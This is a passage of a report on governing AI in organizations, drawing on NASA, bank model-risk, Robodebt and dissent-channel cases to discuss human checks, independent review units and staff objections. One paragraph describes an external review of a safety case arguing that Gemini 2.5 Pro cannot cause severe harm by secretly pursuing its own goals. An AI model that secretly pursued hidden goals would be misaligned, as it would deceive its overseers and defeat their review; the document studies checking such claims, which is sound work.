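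The simulation also suggests that a minimum need not cancel out the benefits of better AI. Including the guarantee, the organization with the best automated checker had costs of about 0.807 per period, compared with 1.203 and 1.835 for those with the two weaker checkers. The guarantee would have to cost far more before the better checker stopped being worthwhile.

A minimum makes the most sense where a failure could hurt many people before anyone noticed, or do harm that nobody could undo. For a system that sorts internal emails, the average is fine. Gan and Gan add that an organization can meet a minimum without people if it has a second working checker or can stop and wait. The agency could hold back refusals for a few days, though the delay would hurt applicants without money for rent. It would also need to keep rechecking some decisions in normal weeks to know when the system had failed.

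### A test for removing a check

People who want to remove or reduce a human check should be able to answer six questions before they do it.

1. What does the check catch when people do it properly? Reviewers who have stopped reading catch very little, which makes their check look useless. The organization should restore the original procedure for a sample of cases, then count the errors that reviewers catch and the correct work they spoil.
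2. What else is the check for? The agency's second officer could correct only a few wrong decisions, but the rechecks could also show whether caseworkers were slipping. At one decision in ten, a month of rechecks would turn up about 3 wrong decisions at the original standard and 19 by month six. At one in thirty, the figures would be 1 and 6, which managers could more easily put down to chance.
3. What result would show that the removal was a mistake, and would anyone see it once the check was gone?
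4. Which cases will keep the check, chosen at random, so that there is something to compare with?
5. How many errors must the organization still catch if the AI fails, and who or what will catch them?
6. Who is making the decision, and what result, by what date, would oblige that person to restore the check?

The Swedish researchers could have answered nearly all of these questions, although their trial did not establish how well radiologists would cope after years of working only with AI. The agency's managers could not have answered any of them in month six, so they had no way of knowing whether they were right to cut the rechecks.

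The full test is too slow for small changes. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) reports, from AWS interviews with 154 executives, that some teams stop asking for approval when a two-week experiment has to wait a month for it. If removing a check is easy to reverse and affects only internal work, a team could answer the questions on one page and keep the check on a random tenth of cases. The full 28 weeks are warranted when removing the check affects whether people get their benefits.

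## Does an independent challenge function survive pressure to deliver?

The six questions about removing a check are of little use if the people answering them have already decided to remove it. At the benefits agency, the managers who cut the second officer's rechecks also had to clear the backlog. An independent challenge function is a unit outside the managers' chain of command that can question or block a use of AI, so such a decision is no longer theirs alone. NASA and the large American banks have had such units for decades, mostly for technology other than AI, and in both places the units have given way under pressure.

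Almost any unit can call itself independent, so it helps to have some tests:

- Who appoints the unit and pays for it? Reviewers whose salaries come from a project have a reason to keep the project going.
- What can it see? If it sees only the project team's summaries, it will usually reach the project team's conclusions.
- Can it stop a use of AI, or can it only give advice?
- Who can overrule it? Barkett and colleagues argue that managers under pressure to ship a product should not be able to override a safety unit that wants to halt it.

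A unit can pass some of these tests and still fail. Before two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, the FAA had the legal power to refuse to certify the model. But Barkett and colleagues recount that Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis on the FAA's behalf, and that FAA managers overruled FAA engineers who raised concerns.

### NASA's safety offices before Columbia

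After the Challenger disaster, a presidential commission told NASA to set up a safety office with direct authority across the agency and independence from the programs it oversaw. NASA opened a headquarters safety office within months. But according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the head of the office never got direct authority, and safety staff still depended on the programs and field centers for money. In 1990 congressional auditors found that the centers' safety offices got most of their funds from the activities they were supposed to oversee. The auditors wanted NASA to fund the offices centrally, but it never did. Programs continued to buy safety work from the centers, and they bought less when they were short of money.

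The shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven astronauts, because foam from its fuel tank had hit the wing during launch. Investigators had expected to find a vigorous safety organization, but found that one official at the Johnson Space Center represented the center, the shuttle program and NASA headquarters, and so had to independently assess his or her own work. NASA listed 4,222 hazards in the most serious category, where a failure would destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. It had granted waivers for 3,233 of them and had left more than a third of those waivers unreviewed for ten years. During the flight, managers refused engineers' requests for images of the wing, so the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the images that might have shown it.

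Congress created NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. In 1996 the panel, which was independent of the shuttle program, reviewed a contract that moved much of the shuttle's safety work to a private company, and concluded that the change had not created unacceptable risks. In 1999 a different team warned that the program was using past success to justify taking more risk. So independent reviewers can be wrong, and the ones who were right about the shuttle had no power to stop a launch. In 2002 a task force suggested giving an independent safety unit one of three "keys" needed to certify a flight, with NASA and its contractor holding the others. Columbia launched the following January without that arrangement.

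The board recommended a separate engineering authority. Graham Warwick reported in FlightGlobal that the board had no confidence in "renewed post-accident vigilance" to keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years.

Its main model was the US Navy, which ran nuclear submarines under two strict safety programs. In the Navy's system, a technical authority with its own funding owns the safety requirements, and a program manager who wants to depart from one must ask permission. This is stronger than inspection because the authority doesn't have to discover the departure first. If an independent unit had owned the benefits agency's rule about reading the file first, the team leader who dropped the rule would have needed a waiver, and the unit would have had a record of the first step in the agency's drift.

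To support the Navy's approach, the board compared cases it had picked for their good records, a weakness shared by most high-reliability research. The board also cited the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently checks rockets for the US Air Force. The failure rate was 2.9 percent for launches it checked and 14.6 percent for commercial launches. The rockets and customers also differed, so the independent check may explain only some of the gap.

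### A simulation of the new authority

NASA set up an Independent Technical Authority, in which senior engineers called technical warrant holders made the safety decisions. Their budgets and managers were separate from those of the programs. Engineers called trusted agents helped them while still working on the projects. NASA then asked researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to help assess the plan.

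In *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005) approached the problem with system dynamics, a way of simulating quantities that feed back on one another over time. They started with two loops. In one, pressure to perform leads to more launches, successful launches raise expectations, and higher expectations add to the pressure. In the other, safety staff fix problems, which makes everyone more complacent, so managers cut back the safety work. An accident may take years to follow, so the cuts seem harmless and managers make more of them. The program therefore most needs a careful safety review when it seems to be going very well.

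The full simulation linked nine parts of the shuttle program, including the launch rate, the age of the shuttles, the skills of the safety staff and the credibility of the new authority. Dulac and colleagues ran it 200 times, varying the features of the authority by up to 30 percent in either direction. The runs fell into two groups.

In more than three-quarters of them, the authority quickly gained credibility and kept risk low for a long time. But its success slowly weakened it. People began to see safety as a solved problem, the quality of safety analyses slipped, and managers moved resources to more urgent work. This decline eventually leveled off. In Dulac and colleagues' example, no serious accident or incident happened until about month 850, roughly 70 years in.

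In the remaining runs, the authority gained credibility and then lost nearly all of it. It had too little staff, resources or support to have a lasting effect. Once its influence fell below a certain point, the decline reinforced itself. Accidents became frequent and managers put more money into safety, but by then the authority had too little credibility to use it well. Its overwhelmed staff issued large numbers of waivers so that the shuttle could keep flying. A period of success therefore weakens even a well-supported authority, and its initial level of support seems to determine whether it collapses.

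The three-quarters figure depends on settings that Dulac and colleagues based on NASA's plan and their own experience of the agency, so it is not an estimate of NASA's chances. The simulation is more useful for suggesting what to watch. The number of waivers was a poor early warning because it shot up only when risk was already rising fast. The number of problems waiting for the authority to investigate rose sooner. Dulac and colleagues also suggested tracking whether the authority could still recruit the best engineers, since staff know which jobs carry prestige.

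An office can get into the same trouble when proposals arrive faster than it can review them. Suppose the benefits agency sets up a challenge unit that can review four proposed changes a month, and managers send it three. When they start using AI for more tasks, they send six, and the queue grows by two a month. After six months, 12 proposals are waiting, so a new one waits three months before its review begins. Managers will look for ways around the unit, and the unit may start approving proposals it has barely read.

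The simulation also showed that the trusted agents remained under pressure from their projects, so the warrant holders made their independent decisions using information from people who weren't independent. In the simulation, contracting out more work had little effect on risk until NASA could no longer oversee its contractors properly, after which risk rose steeply.

### Starliner

Around 2006, NASA dropped the warrant system and moved technical authority into the regular engineering organizations at its field centers, which could still report to the top of the agency without going through program managers. It also gave safety and medical staff their own technical authority. On paper, then, NASA still had an independent challenge function in June 2024, when Boeing's Starliner spacecraft carried two astronauts to the International Space Station on a test flight.

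As Starliner approached the station, five of its thrusters failed and it temporarily lost the ability to move forward. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) describes NASA's February 2026 report on the flight. Thrusters had also failed on both of Starliner's earlier flights, which were uncrewed, and tests before the first flight had shown that the thrusters might overheat. NASA accepted the risk without resolving the problem. In an accompanying statement, NASA conceded that its goal of having two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering and operational decisions.

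Some of this closely resembles Columbia. While the astronauts waited in orbit, some staff felt that NASA had to show that Starliner was unsafe, rather than Boeing having to show that it was safe. One person compared arguing against the prevailing view to "pushing a rock uphill". The pressure had also lasted for years. The launch date kept slipping a little at a time, so the program spent 41 months of a five-year period before the flight within six months of a scheduled launch. Under those conditions, a challenge unit's objections always threaten to delay a launch that is only months away.

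NASA also knew too little about the spacecraft. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) quotes NASA administrator Jared Isaacman as saying that a "limited-touch" approach to buying Starliner had left the agency without the knowledge to certify it confidently. NASA had made a similar choice with the 1996 shuttle contract, which replaced much of its "oversight" of contractors with "insight", meaning that it looked at reviews and measurements instead of inspecting the work directly. According to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*, NASA now plans to return to oversight and rebuild its own engineering staff. Independent reviewers can do little if they can't examine what they are reviewing, which is probably the most important lesson from Starliner for organizations that buy AI.

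A power that takes effect only when somebody declares an emergency is easy to leave unused. NASA's safety office might have had a larger role if the agency had formally declared a mishap during the Starliner flight. *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* reports that a declaration would have passed responsibility for the investigation to that office. NASA did not declare a mishap until 2026, and the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel found that for too long it was unclear who owned the risk and who could make the decision.

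But NASA eventually made the cautious decision to send Starliner home empty and bring the astronauts back on a SpaceX craft. On the empty flight another thruster failed, which left a single thruster controlling one axis of movement. If that one had also failed with astronauts aboard, they would have died. The people asking for more caution prevailed in 2024, as they had not in 2003. It is hard to say how much credit the technical authority deserves, since NASA had another spacecraft available, which made caution far easier than it had been for Columbia.

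The safety panel considers the question open. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026) reports the panel's view that a technical authority needs independence from cost and schedule pressure, the same standards in every program, enough resources and lasting support from leaders. The resources look doubtful, since SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports that budget cuts will reduce NASA's staff to its smallest size since 1960.

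### Bank models and the London Whale

Banks use statistical models to set prices, approve loans and estimate how much they could lose. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and another US regulator issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on the risks of these models. Its central idea was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get them fixed. SR 11-7 said this takes incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers have better incentives when they are separate from the model's developers and their pay doesn't reward approval. They also need the technical skill to find faults, and enough authority and backing from senior managers to get them corrected.

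JPMorgan Chase had a model review group outside its trading offices when the guidance came out, but less than a year later that group approved a faulty model. The bank's Chief Investment Office in London was making very large bets on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The press called one of its traders the London Whale. In January 2012 the bets pushed the bank over its limit for value at risk, an estimate of the most it should expect to lose on all but the worst few trading days. The office was developing a new model that would produce a lower estimate. The reviewers approved it at the end of the month, and the office's reported value at risk fell by about half.

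JPMorgan's internal investigation, published in January 2013, found that the model ran on a chain of spreadsheets and that staff copied figures between them by hand. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rose from 2 to 4 percent, the spreadsheet recorded a change of 33 percent (2 ÷ 6) instead of 67 percent (2 ÷ 3). The error made markets look about half as volatile as they were, though it was not the only reason the estimate fell.

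The reviewers knew about the manual spreadsheets and asked the office to automate them, but approved the model before the office had done so. The investigation found some evidence that they had hurried because the bank was over its limit, and that this may have made them more willing to overlook the flaws. The traders' bets lost more than $6 billion in 2012. The model made the positions look safer and left the traders room to add to them, though it didn't cause the losses.

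JPMorgan's reviewers would have passed most of the four tests. They didn't work for the traders, they could examine the spreadsheets, and the office needed their approval. But the timetable for their review depended on the traders' problem. A unit that can refuse a model is less independent than its place in the organization suggests if it has to decide by Friday because the business is in trouble. A fifth test is therefore who sets the deadline, and whether the change waits if the unit needs longer.

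### What the banking guidance covers now

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance keeps effective challenge and still calls for reviewers with expertise, independence and enough standing to change things. But it excludes generative AI and AI agents, on the grounds that they are new and changing rapidly. It covers a machine-learning model that scores loan applicants but not a chatbot that reads the application and drafts the loan officer's decision, although the chatbot could do as much harm.

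The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks' general duties to manage risk still apply to the excluded systems, and that the regulators plan to ask for information about how banks use AI. For now, each bank has to work out what effective challenge means for an AI agent.

The new guidance is also lenient. The regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticize a bank just for failing to follow it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. A bank may use a model before validating it if the business need is urgent, as long as it tells the people affected about the model's limitations and considers controls such as restricting the model's use. That exception is reasonable for a bank whose fraud model has stopped working. But the London office would surely have called its problem urgent too, even though a model that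 eliminates a breach should be reviewed more slowly than usual.

The regulators add that good validation depends on how rigorous the review is, rather than on where the reviewers sit in the organization. The London Whale case supports this, since the reviewers were in the right place but did poor work. However, reviewers' place in the organization can limit how rigorous they are able to be. NASA's safety staff relied on the shuttle program for resources, so they lacked the means to carry out detailed analyses of their own.

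### Setting up a unit in an office that uses AI

Deployers have published little about how their own challenge units have fared with AI, so the best recent example shows only how such a function was designed. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to arrange an independent review of any AI they used for high-impact decisions, by someone who had not helped develop it. Each agency's chief AI officer could waive such requirements in writing, and had to report the waivers. This makes exceptions visible, which the benefits agency failed to do. But the chief AI officer was also supposed to promote the use of AI, a conflict uncomfortably like that of the Johnson official who held several roles and so controlled both sides of the safety review.

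The table applies the tests to the benefits agency.

| Test | Likely to give way | More likely to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and pays the unit? | The head of operations, from the budget for processing claims | The agency's board, from a separate budget |
| What can it see? | A monthly count of corrections | Case files, results from planted errors and the provider's test records |
| Can it stop a use? | It comments on plans | A change to the AI's role or to human review needs its signature |
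| Who can overrule it? | The head of operations, by going ahead anyway | Only the director, in writing, with a copy to the board |
| Who sets the deadline? | Managers, who have already announced a launch date | A fixed period that starts when the unit has the evidence it asked for |

The person who runs the unit should also have a secure job. The head of the Navy's reactor program serves for at least eight years, so a director who blocks something popular doesn't have to worry about next year's promotion. An agency could appoint its head of challenge for a fixed term and promise a suitable post afterward. The unit should also have at least one person who works only for it, because caseworkers on loan from their teams would be in the same position as NASA's trusted agents.

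A unit like this can fail in the four ways Dulac and colleagues listed for NASA's authority: it can approve something unsafe, block something safe, take too long, or make good decisions that nobody carries out. An agency can reduce delays by sending the unit only changes that widen what the AI does or reduce what people check. The benefits agency made only about half a dozen such changes in eighteen months, and a unit of two or three people could have handled all of them.

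### Getting evidence from the vendor

An organization that buys an AI system normally knows far less about it than the provider does. NASA was in the same position with Starliner. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows how hard it is for outsiders to check a provider's claims, even when the provider publishes a lot. Google DeepMind had published a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not do severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They couldn't tell whether the argument covered only the model or also the tools and memory attached to it, which teams would use it, or how long the conclusion would remain valid. They praised DeepMind for publishing the argument and said it was clearer than most.

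A benefits agency has no need to investigate whether its software is plotting, but the same gaps would matter to it. Before it signs a contract, its challenge unit should ask for:

- the exact version and settings that the provider tested, and whether the agency will get the same ones;
- error rates on documents like the agency's own, broken down by type of case;
- faults that other customers have reported;
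- notice before each update, with time to test it and the option of staying on the old version;
- logs that show what the system read and what it produced for each case.

The clause about updates is especially important. The DeepMind reviewers cite the faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent out in July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. An update that made a benefits system misread incomes would be harder to notice and could last much longer.

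Providers will refuse some of these requests. The Federal Reserve accepts in its guidance that a bank may never see a vendor's code or data, but still expects the bank to understand how the model performs and to compare its output with actual outcomes. The benefits agency can do much of this alone by running the system on closed cases whose correct answers it knows. But it needs the provider's permission to test, and it has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. If the provider won't allow testing or give notice of updates, the challenge unit should be able to block the purchase.

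### When the organization is too small

The DeepMind review took about four months of one person's working time. A charity with twelve employees can't spend that much time on an AI system that sorts grant applications, or keep a separate unit, but it can still meet some of the tests. A trustee who has no part in the daily work could approve changes to the system. Two charities could review each other's cases, since neither has a stake in the other's backlog. Several customers of one provider could split the cost of a proper test and share the result with the whole group. If the charity hires an outside reviewer, the trustees should choose and pay that person. Otherwise, the manager who wants the system will be paying for its review, as NASA's programs paid for theirs.

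A small organization can also agree on a stopping rule in advance, so that nobody has to win an argument with the manager when something goes wrong. Suppose someone rechecks 50 randomly chosen decisions every month, and the charity goes back to sorting applications by hand if more than two are wrong. If 1 percent of decisions are wrong, this rule will stop the system needlessly about once every six years. If 10 percent are wrong, it has an 89 percent chance of stopping the system in the first month. At an error rate of 4 percent, it would take about three months on average. Only the trustees should be able to restart the system or change the rule, because a manager with a pile of unread applications will be tempted to raise the limit to three.

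## Do dissent channels change decisions?

A challenge unit can act only on the problems it hears about, and the people who use an AI tool every day are usually the first to notice its faults. At the benefits agency, only one caseworker reported the seasonal-income error, and the report went no further than the team leader. A dissent channel gives staff a protected way to object to a decision and get an answer from someone above the people who made it. Governments have run such channels for more than fifty years, but there is little evidence about whether they change what an organization does.

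### Why people keep quiet

In 2003 the management researchers Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees about silence at work. Eighty-five percent remembered at least one time when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Most often they feared being seen as negative or as troublemakers. Some also thought speaking up would achieve nothing.

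That sense of futility is common even among people who aren't afraid. According to the National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report* (2026), 61.5 percent of staff in England's National Health Service (NHS) felt safe raising a concern in the 2025 staff survey, but only 47.6 percent believed their organization would act on it. At least 13 percent of staff therefore felt safe but didn't expect action, and promising them protection from retaliation won't give them a reason to speak.

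People also stay silent because they believe the AI system is more likely to be right than they are, and often it is. Suppose the benefits agency's system is right about eligibility in 96 percent of cases, a caseworker deciding alone would be right in 90 percent, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. The system is wrong and the caseworker right in 3.6 percent of cases (0.04 × 0.90), and the reverse holds in 9.6 percent (0.96 × 0.10). A caseworker who always defers will therefore be right in nearly three out of four disagreements.

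The system is wrong in 27 percent of the cases where a caseworker disagrees with it, compared with 4 percent of all cases, so each disagreement is a good reason for someone else to review the file. Deferring to the system is sensible for a single file because the system is usually right, but a caseworker who defers without recording the disagreement deprives the agency of its best sign that the system may be wrong.

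### Overriding, disputing and refusing to sign

The simplest form of dissent is to override one output. A caseworker who corrects a draft protects that applicant, but the system will make the same mistake on the next file. The agency's system produces 80 wrong drafts a week, with various faults, so each of the 40 caseworkers sees about two. One person could take months to collect enough examples of a particular fault to convince a team leader.

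A caseworker who disputes the tool's fitness is arguing that it shouldn't handle a certain kind of case. Only someone with authority over the tool can settle that. The evidence is in files that the caseworker may not be allowed to search, but the agency could pull 300 seasonal workers' files in an afternoon. Whoever receives the objection should therefore have to look for the evidence, instead of asking the caseworker to supply it.

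A caseworker can also refuse to sign a decision. Refusing has some force if the decision then has to wait, but not if the software passes the file to the next free caseworker, who will sign it within the hour. A refused file should go to a senior officer with the reason attached, and stay there until the officer answers. The agency would also have to leave refusals out of its productivity figures, or caseworkers would soon stop refusing.

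### Where the Robodebt warnings stopped

Many people spoke up about Robodebt, an automated scheme that the Australian government used from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The scheme used simple arithmetic rather than AI. It spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. Recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Before Robodebt, officials had helped obtain those records, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024).

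The first warnings came before the scheme began, according to a chronology in Macdonald's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (2023). In November 2014 an official at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, wrote that averaging did not accord with the law. Colleagues repeated the warning in January 2015. One drafted a blunt email about it, but a later version was softer. In March a cabinet committee approved a proposal that mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that an official at the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, had intentionally misled Social Services while the departments were preparing the proposal. Officials had told the social services minister, Scott Morrison, in February that the scheme would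 need a change in the law, but the proposal did not say so.

In early 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told a supervisor and an internal help desk that staff were "being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists". The New Daily's *Top staff ‘resistant’ to Robodebt overhaul* (2022) reports that by about September the general manager for customer compliance knew the department was applying averaging to more people than it had intended. In February 2017 Taylor wrote to the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, fearing that others were misleading Campbell about the scheme. Taylor retired that July. According to the Northern Daily Leader, the royal commission that later investigated Robodebt found that Campbell was uninterested in hearing about problems, whoever raised them.

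This warning reached the top and went no further. A channel that only bypassed Taylor's supervisor would have delivered it to the same person.

Outside oversight didn't stop the Robodebt scheme either. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, examined it in early 2017 and concluded in April that it complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, although she had emailed concerns about averaging tax data two years before the investigation. The government stopped relying solely on averaging nearly five years after the first warning, and only after a recipient had gone to court and the solicitor-general had advised, in September 2019, that averaged data could not by itself prove an overpayment.

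Australian public servants could already take concerns to line managers, integrity units, hotlines and officers authorized to receive whistleblowers' disclosures, according to the Australian Public Service Commission. Most of these channels exist to deal with misconduct, such as theft by a colleague. They are less suited to an employee who thinks a formula gives wrong answers and needs somebody who is required to check it. Several officials told the commission's inquiry that their workplaces were hostile to criticism and treated it as a delay. These officials were under investigation, so they had an incentive to blame the culture, but Taylor's experience supports their account.

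The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended better ways for frontline staff to give feedback and for managers to review and respond to it. It also recommended that senior executives spend time in frontline jobs. The Australian Government accepted all the commission's recommendations, at least in principle. The recommendation on feedback doesn't specify who must reply or by when.

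### Three standing channels

The US State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, so that diplomats could object to foreign policy without going through their ambassadors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has two formal processes for technical disagreements. An employee can file a non-concurrence while a document is under review, or a differing professional opinion once the agency has settled its position. In England, NHS organizations appoint Freedom to Speak Up guardians, who take concerns from staff and press managers to respond.

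| | Dissent Channel | NRC processes | Speak Up guardians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | State Department employees | For a non-concurrence, employees who helped write or review the document; for a differing opinion, employees who dispute a settled position | Anyone who works for an organization with a guardian |
| Who must answer | The secretary of state's policy planning staff | Managers responsible for the decision | The organization's own managers |
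| Deadline | Normally 30 to 60 working days | Targets of 11–15 working days for a non-concurrence and 11–21 for a differing opinion | No fixed national deadline |
| Protection | Rules against reprisal | Rules against reprisal, and a separate right to go to the inspector general or Congress | Confidentiality, with the option of staying anonymous |
| Use | No regular public count | About ten cases a year or fewer | 38,158 cases in 2024/25 |
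| Status | Still in the department's manual in January 2026 | Shorter deadlines since March 2026 | Guardians remain, but their national office has closed |

The results of the Dissent Channel are hard to establish because its messages become public mainly through leaks. In July 2021, a month before Kabul fell, 23 staff at the US embassy there used it to warn that the Afghan government could soon collapse and to urge a faster evacuation. The secretary of state read the message and replied. A day after the message was sent, the White House announced evacuation flights for Afghans who had worked with the United States, but it had already been planning them, so it is unclear how much the dissent contributed.

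A more recent message opposed the dismantling of USAID, the US foreign aid agency, and won its writers an award from the diplomats' professional association. The association's magazine, The Foreign Service Journal (2026), credits the message with prompting congressional inquiries and closer scrutiny inside the government. The government closed the agency anyway. The channel still exists, and the Department of State (2026) still exempts its messages from the department's rules on clearing public statements.

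At the NRC, the main complaint about the dissent process has been that it takes too long. The agency used to need 59 working days for a non-concurrence and aimed for 135 for a differing professional opinion, a target it often missed. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that the agency cut both times sharply in March 2026, after Congress and the president told it to work faster. In two trial runs, it resolved non-concurrences in an average of 7.5 days. One reason is that staff assigned to a case now work only on that case until they finish, instead of fitting it around their normal jobs as before.

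Faster answers should help, since a reply after half a year may come too late to affect anything. But both trials involved non-concurrences, so they don't show whether a panel can work through a dispute about a settled technical position in 21 days. The NRC also now ranks each objection by its importance to safety before deciding how much effort to give it. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) had recommended scaling the response this way, and it is sensible for most disputes. But when an engineer objects that the agency underrates a hazard, the agency may give the objection little time because of the same low rating the engineer is disputing.

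In a paper proposing changes to its inspections, the NRC's staff recorded that they had considered a non-concurrence (a formal staff objection) about how inspectors decide whether a fault is more than minor. In March 2026 the commissioners approved the staff's inspection proposals and asked for more efficient criteria for minor faults, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The process put the existence of the objection on record for the people deciding, which is more than Robodebt's early critics managed with the cabinet committee, but that doesn't mean the objection changed the decision.

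The best figures come from the NHS guardians. The National Guardian's Office counted 7,087 cases in 2017/18 and more than five times as many in 2024/25. The number of guardians also grew, from about 200 in 2017 to 1,519 in March 2026, so cases may have increased partly because more people had a guardian to go to. Many cases are about how colleagues treat each other. In the first half of 2025/26, 41.6 percent involved inappropriate attitudes or behavior, and 17 percent involved the safety or quality of patient care.

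Staff reported suffering for speaking up in only 2.6 percent of those cases, and 74.1 percent of the people who gave feedback said they would do it again. Both figures are encouraging, but feedback covered fewer than a third of cases, and people too frightened to approach a guardian aren't counted at all. The totals also don't show how often hospitals changed what they were doing. Across the NHS, the staff survey's score for speaking up fell to a five-year low in 2025, even though guardians handled near-record numbers of cases.

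The national office that trained and supported the guardians closed at the end of June 2026. Under the arrangements described in NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up*, each organization is now responsible for its own guardians, NHS England provides basic training and collects data from hospital trusts, and the health inspectorate checks the arrangements. The office's separate reviews of problem areas have ended, though many people consulted felt these had not had the intended impact. Some also worried that guardians would hesitate to confide in NHS England, which has authority over their employers. Losing the old office's support seems serious, since more than a third of the calls to its support team came from guardians who needed help with their role, often because their leaders gave them too little backing or time.

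### Can an organization assign someone to disagree?

An organization that hears no objections may appoint a devil's advocate or rotate staff through a "red team" that argues against each proposal. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether this works as well as having someone who really disagrees, and describes the experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

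In the first experiment, begun in 1998, groups of four discussed how much compensation an injured person should receive. Participants sat behind partitions and communicated by computer, and the researchers had scripted the messages each one saw from the others. The participants all favored a low award. In some groups, a scripted member argued for a high award, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, using the same arguments in both cases. People who faced the sincere dissenter then considered both sides, while people who faced the devil's advocate came up with more arguments for what they already believed.

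In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) then tried to make the devil's advocate more convincing. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds with either a sincere dissenter or one of three devil's advocates: one known to agree with the assigned argument, one known to disagree with it, and one whose view was unknown. Participants then suggested as many solutions as they could. Those who faced the sincere dissenter produced more solutions and more creative ones. None of the devil's advocates made a significant difference, even the one known to believe the argument, who differed from the sincere dissenter only in having been asked by the experimenter to argue it.

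Nemeth's explanation is that nobody can change the mind of someone playing a part, so people stop trying and stop thinking. This fits the results, but the experiments used typed scripts and counted ideas rather than measuring whether anyone made a better decision.

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) describes a later experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. People tend to look for information that supports the choice they already prefer, and real disagreement within a group reduced this tendency more than a devil's advocate did. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, found that groups were less inclined to keep putting money into a losing option when their members disagreed from the start and one of them also played devil's advocate. A formal role may therefore help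 a group make use of a disagreement that already exists.

This is a reason not to assign the red-team role by rota when the job is to argue. By the third meeting everyone will know that the person arguing is just taking their turn, and managers may leave more confident than they arrived. A rota is fine when the job is to break something. If a caseworker finds a kind of application that the AI reliably misreads, the failure is real whether or not the caseworker believed beforehand that it existed.

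Before deciding whether to extend the system to renewals, the benefits agency could ask every caseworker for a private written opinion, then invite some of those opposed to argue against the extension. If nobody is opposed, it could ask the second officer or a group that represents claimants to do so. That would probably do more good than telling a supporter to object.

### What the cases with results share

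In the clearer successes, objectors could stop the action themselves or reached someone who could still change the decision. Sailors on aircraft carriers could stop flights, and the engineers who doubted Starliner prevailed while NASA could still bring the astronauts home another way.

Robodebt's critics had no such opportunity once ministers had approved the scheme. The Northern Daily Leader reports that the royal commission found the government could not achieve the promised savings without averaging. Anyone who objected to the averaging was therefore also objecting to the budget. The benefits agency would be in the same position once it had left ten posts empty because it assumed the AI worked.

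This suggests that the agency should accept objections both before and after a change takes effect. The person who answers them should be outside the line of managers who want the change, have access to the files, and be able either to pause the AI's use on the disputed cases or to send the matter straight to a unit that can. They should answer in writing by a fixed date. The agency could also publish how many objections it received and how many led to changes, because a low number of objections may mean either that staff are content or that they have given up.

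All of this rests on a handful of cases, most of them famous because something went badly wrong. Mistaken objections rarely become public, and neither do those that a sensible manager resolved quickly. The experiments on devil's advocates were randomized, but they studied conversations in small groups, not dissent channels. Nobody seems to have compared similar organizations with and without a dissent channel to see which corrected their mistakes sooner.

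An agency with several offices could test a dissent channel by opening it in a randomly chosen half of them. It would plant the same recurring fault in altered copies of closed cases at every office, then count the days until someone with the power to suspend the tool heard about the fault and the days until that person acted on it.

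## What makes people report near misses in AI-assisted work?

A dissent channel suits someone who objects to a decision, but caseworkers mostly notice smaller problems, such as a wrong sum in one draft. A near miss is an error that could have caused harm but did not, like the seasonal-income error each time a caseworker at the benefits agency quietly corrected it. American aviation has collected reports of near misses for fifty years, and many other industries have copied its system.

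### How pilots came to report their own mistakes

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington, killing everyone aboard. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. NASA's *CALLBACK* (2026) recounts that six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

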